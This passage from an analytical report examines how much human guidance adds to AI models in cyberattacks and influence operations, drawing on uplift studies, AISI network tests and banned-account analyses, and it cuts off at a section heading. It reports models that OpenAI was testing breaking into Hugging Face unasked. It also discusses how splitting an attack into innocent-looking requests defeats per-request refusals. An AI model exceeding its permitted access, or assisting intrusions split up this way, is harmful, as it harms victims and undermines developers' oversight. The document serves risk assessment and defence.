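Most of the visible errors expose the operation, and readers or investigators may notice them before the operator does. Bad Grammar posted messages in which the model refused to write what the operators wanted. Another Russian network, Doppelganger, posted an AI-written comment about Ukraine under a video about Gaza. LKM Company's supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. On the first day that DC Weekly used AI, one of its articles included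 a notice that GPT-3 had written it, which helped Wack and colleagues date the change.

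## How much a person's guidance adds when it is measured

When DC Weekly switched to AI, researchers had a rare chance to compare an operation before and after it started using a model. For most operations, nobody knows what the operator or the model would have achieved without the other. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task to a model alone, a person alone, and a person working with a model.

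Suppose the model alone solves 40% of a set of problems, the person alone solves 20%, and the two together solve 50%. The person's guidance adds 10 percentage points to the model's score, while the model adds 30 points to the person's, a gain researchers call uplift. If the model alone solved 60%, uplift would still be 30 points, even though the person's guidance had made the result worse. So a study that only compares people with and without AI can't show what the people contributed.

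Few studies include all three arrangements, and most of them use exercises rather than real attacks. Results have also changed so fast that a 2024 finding is a poor guide to a 2026 model.

### Giving a model the steps

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where players look for weaknesses in deliberately vulnerable systems and prove success by finding a secret string called a flag. In one setup, each model got only the goal and the files. In the other, it also got a series of questions written by people, such as which file contained the login details and which contained the flaw. The last question always asked for the flag.

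The questions give the agent a partial plan by listing what to look for and in what order. If planning had been the main obstacle, they should have helped a lot.

| Model | Tasks solved without the questions (of 40) | Tasks solved with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 |
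| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 |
| Total (of 320) | 31 | 35 |

The total rose from 31 to 35, or from 9.7% to 10.9%. Even this small gain may not come entirely from the plan, because the questions also changed how many turns an agent had. An agent had 15 turns for a whole task without the questions and five turns per question with them, so it had 25 turns for a task with five questions.

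The breakdown did help with some harder tasks. Without it, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but GPT-4o used it to solve one that had taken 52 minutes. When the researchers allowed three attempts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a more flexible way to use the command line, its success rate was 20% without the questions and 27.5% with them. It also solved a task that had taken people just over two hours.

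o1-preview completed about 47% of the subtasks on average but found only 10% of the flags. On the hardest task, which had taken the fastest team nearly 25 hours, the questions pointed to the right kind of attack, but no model could carry it out. These models often failed to carry out the work even when a person had done much of the planning.

### Hints for an agent on a real network

By 2025, agents could do more with a hint. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. They gave several AI agents the same task, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to subagents and another component checks what they find.

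The better of two ARTEMIS versions scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 weaknesses, of which nine were real. Weaknesses earned more points if they were more serious or technically difficult.

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but it beat only two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and none in an older research framework. People wrote all three programs, so part of what looks like the model's own performance is human guidance supplied in advance.

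Such guidance can also hinder the model. *Incalmo* (2025) describes a system in which the model chooses among five high-level tasks and other software turns each choice into commands. On the university network, Incalmo stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues blamed its rigid task structure.

To test guidance more directly, the researchers then chose four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each attempt. ARTEMIS found three of the weaknesses with the most detailed hints, but none of those three with the two vaguest kinds. The paper gives conflicting results for the fourth. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a promising weakness, not exploiting it.

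This differs from the result on Cybench's hardest task, where pointing to the right method had not been enough. But the experiment covered only four weaknesses, with one attempt at each level, and the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, which is Kambhampati's Clever Hans problem again. The experiment therefore shows what an agent could do with perfect advice, which most operators can't give because they rarely know where the flaw is.

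The agents were worse than people at telling real findings from false ones. Eight of the ten professionals reported no false weaknesses, while 45% of the reports from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were false. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

The agent also had some advantages. It investigated several machines in parallel, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. It got into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load the page. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

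The conditions favoured all the attackers, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Ten people are also too few for a reliable ranking.

### When people hold the model back

A person who doesn't know the answer may add little or make the result worse. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university competition. They gave participants a chat assistant with a choice of models and separately ran autonomous agents on the same 17 challenges. The challenges were new, so the models could not have memorised published solutions.

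The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 in model use. The researchers concluded from 2,299 chat messages that vague prompts and missing context often held participants back more than the models' reasoning did. Many participants had intended to work with the assistant step by step, but handed it whole challenges as time ran short. Less experienced participants often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer.

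Participants with more hacking expertise gave technical details and did better. People who knew little about hacking but were experienced with AI also reached competitive scores. So the value of guidance depends on who gives it, and skill at directing a model can partly make up for a lack of hacking skill.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, though. The agents could run tools and act on the results themselves, while the participants worked through a chat. Most participants were undergraduates, and 17 of the 41 had never entered such a competition. Using the best of the 12 agent set-ups also favors the agents, since performance varied widely between designs. An expert directing the best agent might have beaten every team.

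A larger competition suggests that AI helps strong teams less. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges in November 2025. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and the human-only teams solved 16%. The best human-only team solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32.

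The company's headline figure is a solve rate 3.2 times as high for AI teams as for human teams. It calculated this by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge and averaging the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. A challenge solved by 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams counts as a fivefold advantage. Among the top 5% of teams, the figure fell to 1.69.

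Teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so it has an interest in concluding that staff need to learn to use agents. It reported that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* described them as slightly slower on average. In both accounts, the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams. The competition had no group of agents working alone, so it shows uplift from AI but not how much the human overseers added.

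### The same challenges with chatbots and with agents

A randomised trial avoids the problem of teams choosing their own group. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They gave half of the 157 participants access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half no AI. Everyone attempted three simulated multi-step attacks.

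AI raised the completion rate for the easiest attack by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started but didn't help them equally with every later step. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

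Some of the same researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all of them for under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. A person had to step in only when a program froze.

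| Arrangement | Result on the harder challenges |
|---|---|
| People alone | Almost nobody finished |
| People with 2025 chatbots | Almost nobody finished |
| 2026 agents with minimal oversight | Solved, in under an hour each |

This comes close to the three-way comparison, but the models in the third row were newer than those in the second and could run commands themselves instead of advising a person who ran them. The results can't show how much each difference mattered. At least one agent also used progress that another model had left on the target, so its success was partly due to that model's work.

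The 2026 agents had already solved every challenge, so the study couldn't measure what an expert's guidance would have added. It shows only that these challenges no longer needed that guidance. For an operator with few skills, this removes much of the gap that kept the trial's novices from finishing.

### Simulated company networks

The agents' success on short challenges might not carry over to a long intrusion, where they have to keep track of many machines. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test this. An attack on it has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and works without human direction.

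In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, AISI reported. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

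If all 32 steps were independent and equally likely to fail, a 60% success rate would mean that the agent got each one right about 98.4% of the time. Models had become reliable enough to carry out a long attack without anyone checking their work between steps. AISI also found that models performed better as it let them process more text, up to its limit of 100 million tokens. Extra computing can therefore replace some of the corrections a person would otherwise have to make.

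AISI's shorter tasks show how far models had come since Cybench. Six of them would take an expert at least eight hours, by AISI's timings or estimates, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without the human-written questions, the 2024 models had failed on everything that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The times aren't strictly comparable, because a typical expert would need longer than the fastest team for the same task. The real improvement is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, but the mismatch is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

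In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the frontier. On The Last Ones, one of these models, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reported that another, Kimi K3, later reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged step 28.5.

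AISI could not tell whether such stalls came from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to plan and act over a long task. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling a stalled model what to do next. If the model carried out that step and went on to finish the task, planning was probably the problem, but if it failed at the step, it lacked the skill.

AISI also has evidence that models can find attack paths people would probably miss. It had models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The attack combined five steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in model use. AISI said its engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and that a routine review would probably have missed it. This is more convincing evidence of tactical planning than a solved exercise, because nobody had designed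 the systems to contain a solution.

However, the simulated networks have no defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests in which an attacking agent took over every machine in an undefended network. When the researchers added a defending agent, the attacker's success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. Attackers have to change their plans when a defender reacts, and a mistake that would otherwise be harmless can end the attack.

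### When the work needs hands

In cybersecurity an agent can carry out its own plan, but in a laboratory a person has to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped people with little laboratory experience complete tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

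Four of the people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). There were too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate.

The models seemed to help people get further. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the group with models for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers combined the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

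Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69% of people with models succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of people without them. On another task, models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice who depends on a model for knowledge has little basis for noticing such a mistake. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment.

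Models helped people much more when the task was to give an answer on a computer than when they had to work with their hands. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The assisted novices often came close to or exceeded the scores of models working alone.

### What 832 banned accounts add

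Unlike experiments, which measure what people and models can do, bans show what people tried to do. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools and 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The difference doesn't show that Claude was bad at lateral movement, because a person who never gets into a network has no reason to ask for help moving through it, and many attackers may have preferred to do that part themselves or with older tools.

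Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 with three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and what impact the activity had or could have had. It added these parts together, so someone who had used Claude to write working malware would get a substantial score even if Anthropic knew of no victims. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero.

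The score ranks cases by how much concern they deserve, and Anthropic says it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It doesn't measure uplift either, because nobody observed the same users working without Claude. A program that Claude writes to save an expert an afternoon could count as a large contribution from the model, even though the expert would have managed without it.

The study suggests that users' skill made little difference to the range of attack techniques they used. According to Anthropic, the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Technical skill also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. These figures are consistent with the model having done much of the technical work, but they don't show whether unskilled users' attacks worked as often as skilled users' did.

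Better detection of riskier users could have raised the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score from 33% to 56%, even if attackers had not changed. Suppose there were 1,000 riskier users and 2,000 less risky ones in each half of the study year. If Anthropic caught 20% of both groups in the first half, riskier users would make up 200 of 600 bans, or 33%. If it caught 50% of the riskier users and still 20% of the others in the second half, riskier users would make up 500 of 900 bans, or 56%.

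So detection could explain the whole rise if Anthropic became about two and a half times better at catching riskier users relative to other users. That would be a big improvement in six months, but possible for a company that was building new tools to detect these users.

Anthropic's choice of accounts could add to the effect. It included only those with enough detail to classify, and someone who directs an agent through an intrusion leaves a more detailed record than someone who asks for a piece of code. Newer models may also have raised the scores by doing more of the work, since the model's contribution is part of the score.

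Guru and colleagues point to a change in what people asked for. Between the two halves, tool development fell by 12%, while account discovery (finding the valid user accounts on a compromised system) rose by 8.9%. This fits a real move towards work inside victims' networks, but better detection of such work would change these figures too, so they aren't independent evidence.

### From scarce execution to scarce checking

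In the 2024 tests, the models were usually limited more by their ability to carry out a plan than by the lack of one. Eight models together solved only four more tasks out of 320 when given a human-written breakdown, and they failed the hardest tasks even when the questions pointed to the right method.

In 2025 the results were more mixed. ARTEMIS could exploit weaknesses once a detailed hint pointed to them, so it lacked the judgement to choose where to look, which is part of tactical planning. Novices using chatbots were still limited by execution, because they had to carry out the model's advice themselves. Many also didn't know how to ask for what they needed. The competition that Tang and colleagues studied suggests that removing an inexperienced person from the process could improve the result.

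By the spring of 2026, the best models could complete long attacks on undefended practice networks without a human plan. Someone with no knowledge of hacking could start them on challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve. Models' scores on classical planning tests improved over much the same period. Downloadable models were some months behind, so an operator who wanted to avoid a company's monitoring still had to supply more of the skill or accept more failures.

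Checking probably remained scarce for longer, but most of these tests can't show that because they check the agent's work automatically. A submitted flag is marked right or wrong, and a simulated network registers each completed step. The university network had no flags, and even the best agent there was wrong about two of its 11 findings. To measure what a human checker adds, researchers would need to run the same agent on a defended network without flags, once alone and once with a person reviewing its findings.

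## What human-directed misuse shows about planning ceilings

The argument that models that plan badly cannot do much harm has three premises. The first is that models retrieve and adapt known plans but do not reliably make new ones. The second is that serious harm requires reliable long-range planning, and the third is that the model must do this planning itself. The misuse cases weaken the third premise most.

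### When the operator does the planning

Premise 3 is false for misuse because, as the GTG-20006 case showed, an operator can supply whatever planning the model lacks. Operators can also reuse plans they could not have written themselves, from an instruction file or a public framework. The model may add some planning of its own, as Claude did when it picked out the water utility's industrial gateway. An operation can draw on all three sources, so a limit on the model's planning does not limit the operation's.

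A planning ceiling affects how often a person has to step in. Suppose an attack needs 60 hours of an agent's work, and the agent can plan reliably for only four hours at a time. A person can still complete the attack by dividing it into 15 four-hour stretches. Some tasks can't be divided this way because an early choice depends on what will happen much later. Intrusions can be divided fairly well because the usual order of their steps is common knowledge.

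Premise 3 remains reasonable when there is no operator, because a model pursuing a goal nobody gave it would have to do its own planning.

### Attackers who can give up on hard targets

Premise 2 is most plausible when an attacker needs one particular victim. Criminals who only want money can pick whoever is easiest to rob, as the FortiGate attacker did.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates show how much damage this can do. According to Anthropic, they took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They needed some planning, since each step of an intrusion depends on earlier ones, but one of their breaches went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A failed attempt would also have mattered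 little to them, because another company would have been just as good a target.

Slow patching leaves such attackers many known flaws to exploit. The American telecoms company Verizon reviewed more than 31,000 security incidents for its 2026 breach report and found that 31% of breaches started with a software flaw (CGTN, 2026). Verizon also warned that attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. An attacker that quick needs only a short plan, because many organisations won't have installed the fix yet.

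Even attack code that doesn't work takes up defenders' time. After PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released fixes for two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of useless attack programs appeared online. Defenders had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

Harming a chosen, well-defended target usually requires reliable planning, so a narrower version of premise 2 still holds. It covers some of the attacks people fear most, such as those on a power grid, but leaves out many of the victims in the threat reports.

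### Known plans and new flaws

Premise 1 is out of date for puzzles with written rules, but it may still be true of real intrusions. Even if it is, that is little reassurance, because reported attacks mostly follow well-known plans. Approximate retrieval works best when the training data contain many examples of a task, and people have written about stolen passwords and unpatched servers for decades.

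In a Verizon and Anthropic study of how attackers used AI to develop malware, fewer than 2.5% of observations involved less common techniques with few earlier examples, according to theCUBE Research. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) found that attackers' autonomous agents also relied on standard tools. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said attackers were mainly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, Khaama Press reported in *Autonomous Cyberattacks*.

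The 2.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes largely from the same banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. They sorted 13,873 observations and found a MITRE ATT&CK category for every one. Those categories are so broad that an attack through a previously unknown flaw could still count as a familiar technique. Attackers may also ask for common techniques because they work. The figure therefore suggests that attackers can manage with familiar methods, but it doesn't show that models can't do anything else.

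There is at least one probable exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first case in which Google believed a criminal had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The flaw let someone with a valid password get past a second login check, because the software's developer had written in an exception to that check that was too permissive. Google inferred that a model had helped because the attack code had a textbook style and included an invented severity score. Google may have stopped the attackers before they used the code.

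Nobody had described the flaw, so a model could not have retrieved it. But a model could have recognised a familiar kind of mistake in unfamiliar code, as approximate retrieval would predict. Supporters of premise 1 can therefore accept the case, but they can't also say that a model which only adapts known material is limited to known attacks.

### The case that this is ordinary tool use

Sceptics can reply that the people in these cases were already dangerous and have only gained better tools. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. When it banned the Russian-speaking malware developer, it found nothing in ChatGPT's answers that the developer could not have got from public sources.

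Jiwon Lim made this case more fully in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lim argued that AI makes existing attacks faster and cheaper, but that people still have to direct the models and check their output. Two strains of ransomware, for example, had the same encryption flaws because their makers had used the same AI-generated templates. Lim also cited the security company CrowdStrike, which expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most. These groups know enough to check a model's work but previously lacked the staff to work this fast.

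CrowdStrike counted an 89% rise in attacks by AI-using adversaries between 2024 and 2025, and Lim pointed out that most of these attacks relied on existing methods. That count could rise without any increase in total attacks if existing attackers started using AI.

The sceptics are right about much of the evidence from 2024 and 2025, when models mostly gave advice or wrote code. But "no new capability" describes only the kinds of attack that are possible, so it would still be true of a criminal who used to rob four companies a year and now robs forty. Some operators, such as the FortiGate attacker, also appear to have been much less dangerous without AI.

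The sceptics' case also doesn't support the argument that models' poor planning limits harm. If most of the harm comes from old plans, a model's inability to write new ones can't prevent much of it.

The best-known general defence of this outlook is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations have to build products, change how people work and satisfy regulators before they benefit from a new capability.

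The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that they look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals choosing software to predict sepsis, when the most aggressive users determine how quickly a technology starts to matter. Its examples of aggressive users are doctors who consult ChatGPT on their own initiative, government officials, and the AI companies themselves. Criminals are an even better example because they don't need a compliance department's approval.

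The two sides are closer on misuse than their titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI, and that their view of misuse depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. So even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, it could still spread quickly among criminals.

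### How a ceiling rations skilled attention

A planning ceiling could still limit harm by making skilled people the scarce resource. Suppose again that an attack needs 60 hours of an agent's work. Each time the agent reaches the limit of what it can plan, a skilled person spends 15 minutes giving it the next part of the plan. The ceiling then determines how many attacks one person can direct in a 40-hour week spent only on this work.

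| Agent can plan reliably for | Stretches per attack | Human time per attack | Attacks one person can direct per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 15 hours | 2.7 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 3.75 hours | 10.7 |
| 12 hours | 5 | 1.25 hours | 32 |
| 60 hours | 1 | 15 minutes | 160 |

The number of attacks a group can direct rises in proportion to its agents' planning ceiling. A group with three skilled operators could direct about eight attacks a week if its agents could plan for one hour, but 96 if they could plan for 12. The best argument for taking planning ceilings seriously in misuse is that a low ceiling can keep a small group from carrying out hundreds of attacks, even though it doesn't prevent a serious one.

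The example assumes that a skilled person can always get the agent going again and that nothing else limits the group. In practice, the group may run out of suitable victims or of people to sell the data. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers use models for research and troubleshooting, which lets them save their own effort for strategy, as a group short of skilled people would want to do.

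A ceiling limits harm much less if unskilled people can direct the agents. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals had used since at least August. The bureau said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The warning is consistent with the British tests in which agents solved simulated attacks from prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, though it doesn't measure how often unskilled users succeed.

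CrowdStrike expected mid-level groups to gain the most because they can check a model's output, so skilled attention is probably still scarce for attacks on well-defended organisations. An unskilled operator with a good framework may do well until the framework falsely reports a success.

### Seeking power without an operator

The misuse cases don't show that a model could try to take power from people for its own ends. Carlsmith's conditions require plans that serve the system's own objectives, and in these cases the operator supplied the objective. When an agent steals passwords because a criminal asked for them, the theft is evidence that it can gain access to systems, but not that it would do so to serve objectives of its own.

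Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further observation might settle the matter. Misuse is not speculative in this sense, because it has already happened. The AI Futures Project rejects labeling some risks speculative and then giving them less priority.

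The break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing is better evidence on this question than any of the misuse cases, because nobody had asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed a simple, similar case in which a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. They argued that its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

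The incident partly supports them, since the behaviour appeared during a test and OpenAI strengthened its security afterwards. But by then the models had already broken into another company, and an early test protects people only if its effects are contained. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging inadequate safeguards. OpenAI rejected the allegations.

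If models turned out to be poor long-range planners, that would be a good reason to worry less about them seeking power, but a weak one to worry less about criminals using them, since criminals can supply the plan themselves.

### A ceiling that moves

Arguments that rely on a planning ceiling also need a date, because the ceiling has risen quickly. Verizon described AI's main effect on attacks as "currently operational", meaning that AI automated and scaled up techniques defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon warned in the same report that this assessment might already be obsolete.

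Lim wrote in 2026 that autonomous attacks were still "largely aspirational". In November Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and exploitation of flaws without a person involved. Its investigators found an exposed server running a framework called exploit_agent, which connected several models. The framework compared popular web applications before and after a security fix to identify the flaw, then wrote and launched an attack. Comments in its settings were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

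The stronger headline on Greg Otto's CyberScoop article, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes too far if it means that no person was needed at any stage. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* noted that Google distinguished what it had seen from attacks that are autonomous from start to finish. Somebody had set up exploit_agent and given it access to the models. The server also held stolen data, but that doesn't show which thefts, if any, the framework had carried out alone.

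Google also found that such frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that help defenders catch them. It expects these tools to become stealthier and more independent. For now, an attacker who needs to avoid detection has a reason to keep a person involved, even if the agent could finish the job alone.

Researchers disagree about how fast the ceiling will keep rising, as part of a wider dispute about AI. The AI Futures Project expects models to start improving themselves within two to ten years, after which most present limits would no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slower progress on important real-world tasks that are hard to simulate and in which mistakes have serious consequences. They note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because letting them learn from crashes would have been unsafe.

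By Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion, there is less reason to expect slow progress in hacking than in driving, because attackers can practise on copies of real software, an agent often learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, and the victim suffers most of the harm from a mistake. Influence operations are harder to practise, since no simulator can reliably show whether a post will persuade people. As of May 2026, Google had found no breakthrough in what AI could do for these operations. Planning ceilings may differ between kinds of misuse, so a ceiling measured in one may be a poor guide to another.

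### Approval as evidence

An operator's approval of each stage doesn't show that the model needed the operator. GTG-1002's operators approved the break-in and the use of stolen passwords, so they had the authority to stop the attack, but we can't tell from this what Claude would have done if nobody had reviewed its work.

Operators have several reasons to require human approval even if the agent could manage without it. A spy may need a superior's permission before entering a foreign ministry's network. A criminal may worry that a clumsy move will alert the victim, or may not trust the software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect legitimate businesses to keep people in control for a similar reason, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors.

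A gate can be weak evidence that the agent needed help. Suppose that operators use gates in 90% of operations where the agent needs help and in 60% of those where it doesn't, and that the two kinds of operation are equally common. Among 200 operations, 90 of the 100 where the agent needs help would have gates, and so would 60 of the other 100. The chance that the agent needed help would therefore be 60% in an operation with a gate (90 of 150), compared with 50% across all operations.

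The operator's corrections would be much better evidence. The agent probably depended on them if the operator often rejected its proposals and the corrected versions succeeded. If the operator approved nearly everything within seconds, the agent probably didn't depend on corrections, at least for the stages the operator reached.

The absence of a human approval gate also proves little about whether an attack succeeded. The lone attacker let an agent choose its own targets and work without supervision, but the agent failed to get into any of them.

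### Safety tests with a person in them

Many safety tests measure what a model can do alone. The results matter for power-seeking and unsupervised attacks, but they can badly understate what an operator could do with the same model.

Suppose an attack has six stages, and the model gets through each one 60% of the time. Working alone, with one try at each stage, it completes about 5% of attacks (0.6⁶). Suppose instead that a person can recognise when a stage has failed and give the model up to three tries at each one. If the tries are independent, the model gets through each stage about 94% of the time and completes about 67% of attacks. A developer that tested the model only on its own, with one try per stage, might conclude that it was nearly harmless.

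Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. The example still suggests a fuller test, in which researchers could give the model a competent written plan, connect it to a public attack framework, and let a person correct it at fixed points. They could then report the success rate and how much of a skilled person's time each success required. If that time fell from ten hours to ten minutes between two models, the risk of misuse would have risen a lot, even if neither model could finish the attack alone.

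Tests should also vary the person's skill, to measure both how much the model can do with an expert's direction and whether it can replace expertise when a novice uses it. They should cover ordinary chat as well as agents. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the actors they studied had misused Claude Code, but those who used only the chat window had statistically similar risk scores.

Tests like these are slow. The biology trial with novices took eight weeks, and developers may replace the models being tested before the results of such a trial appear. A faster option is to write one standard set of plans and hints and give it to every new model. This test would leave out a real operator's mistakes and bad advice, but researchers could repeat it within days.

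There is no agreed way to combine this evidence. Goldstein and Sastry's *The PPOu Framework* described existing approaches to assessing the risk of malicious use as fragmented. Investigators have a similar problem with real attacks, because MITRE ATT&CK has entries for individual techniques but none for an agent that links them or chooses its own targets. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was discussing with MITRE how to fill this gap.

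### What the model sees and what the developer sees

When a person holds the plan, the model may see only fragments of it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a deceptive email to a company's employee. An attacker could ask a model to collect public information from social media, choose people to contact and write a persuasive message. Each request could be innocent, and the harm comes from how the attacker combines the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that only the attacker's orchestration code contains this information about how the answers are combined, so a model can't reliably refuse to take part.

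The case of the Russian-speaking malware developer is a strong argument against relying on refusals. The developer asked for ordinary-looking pieces of code, and a model that refused every request of that kind would be useless to programmers.

The argument applies less well to an agent that coordinates an attack, because an agent that reads standing instructions, remembers earlier work and assigns tasks may have access to most of the plan. GTG-1002's subagents each saw little of the plan, but GTG-2002's instruction file explicitly described the methods of attack. The more planning an operator delegates, the more information the model has when deciding whether to help.

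A developer can review everything an account has done, which gives it more information than the model has in a single session. A request to test a password looks harmless alone, but much less so after the same user has scanned thousands of gateways and asked how to hide a program from security software. OpenAI says this is why it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream, in places like email filters and web browsers, but monitoring whole accounts is a useful layer between the model and those defences.

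A single account may contain only part of an operation. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts that were active in the same narrow periods. Each seemed to have its own job, such as setting up private network connections or adapting browser extensions, and OpenAI had to compare the accounts to see that they belonged together. It also banned Chinese-speaking operators who had used ChatGPT for deceptive emails and malware, and had looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek's model, which OpenAI could not monitor.

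Attackers' use of stolen AI keys adds to the uncertainty. Help Net Security reported that in some cases in 2026, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in AI and computing charges in a day. A sudden bill that large is easy to notice, but a patient attacker might avoid notice by using a large company's account more sparingly.

Closer monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that giving a model enough information to judge its users' intentions would mean storing a lot of personal data that someone could steal. Developers that review whole accounts face much the same problem.

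### Bans, classifiers and verified access

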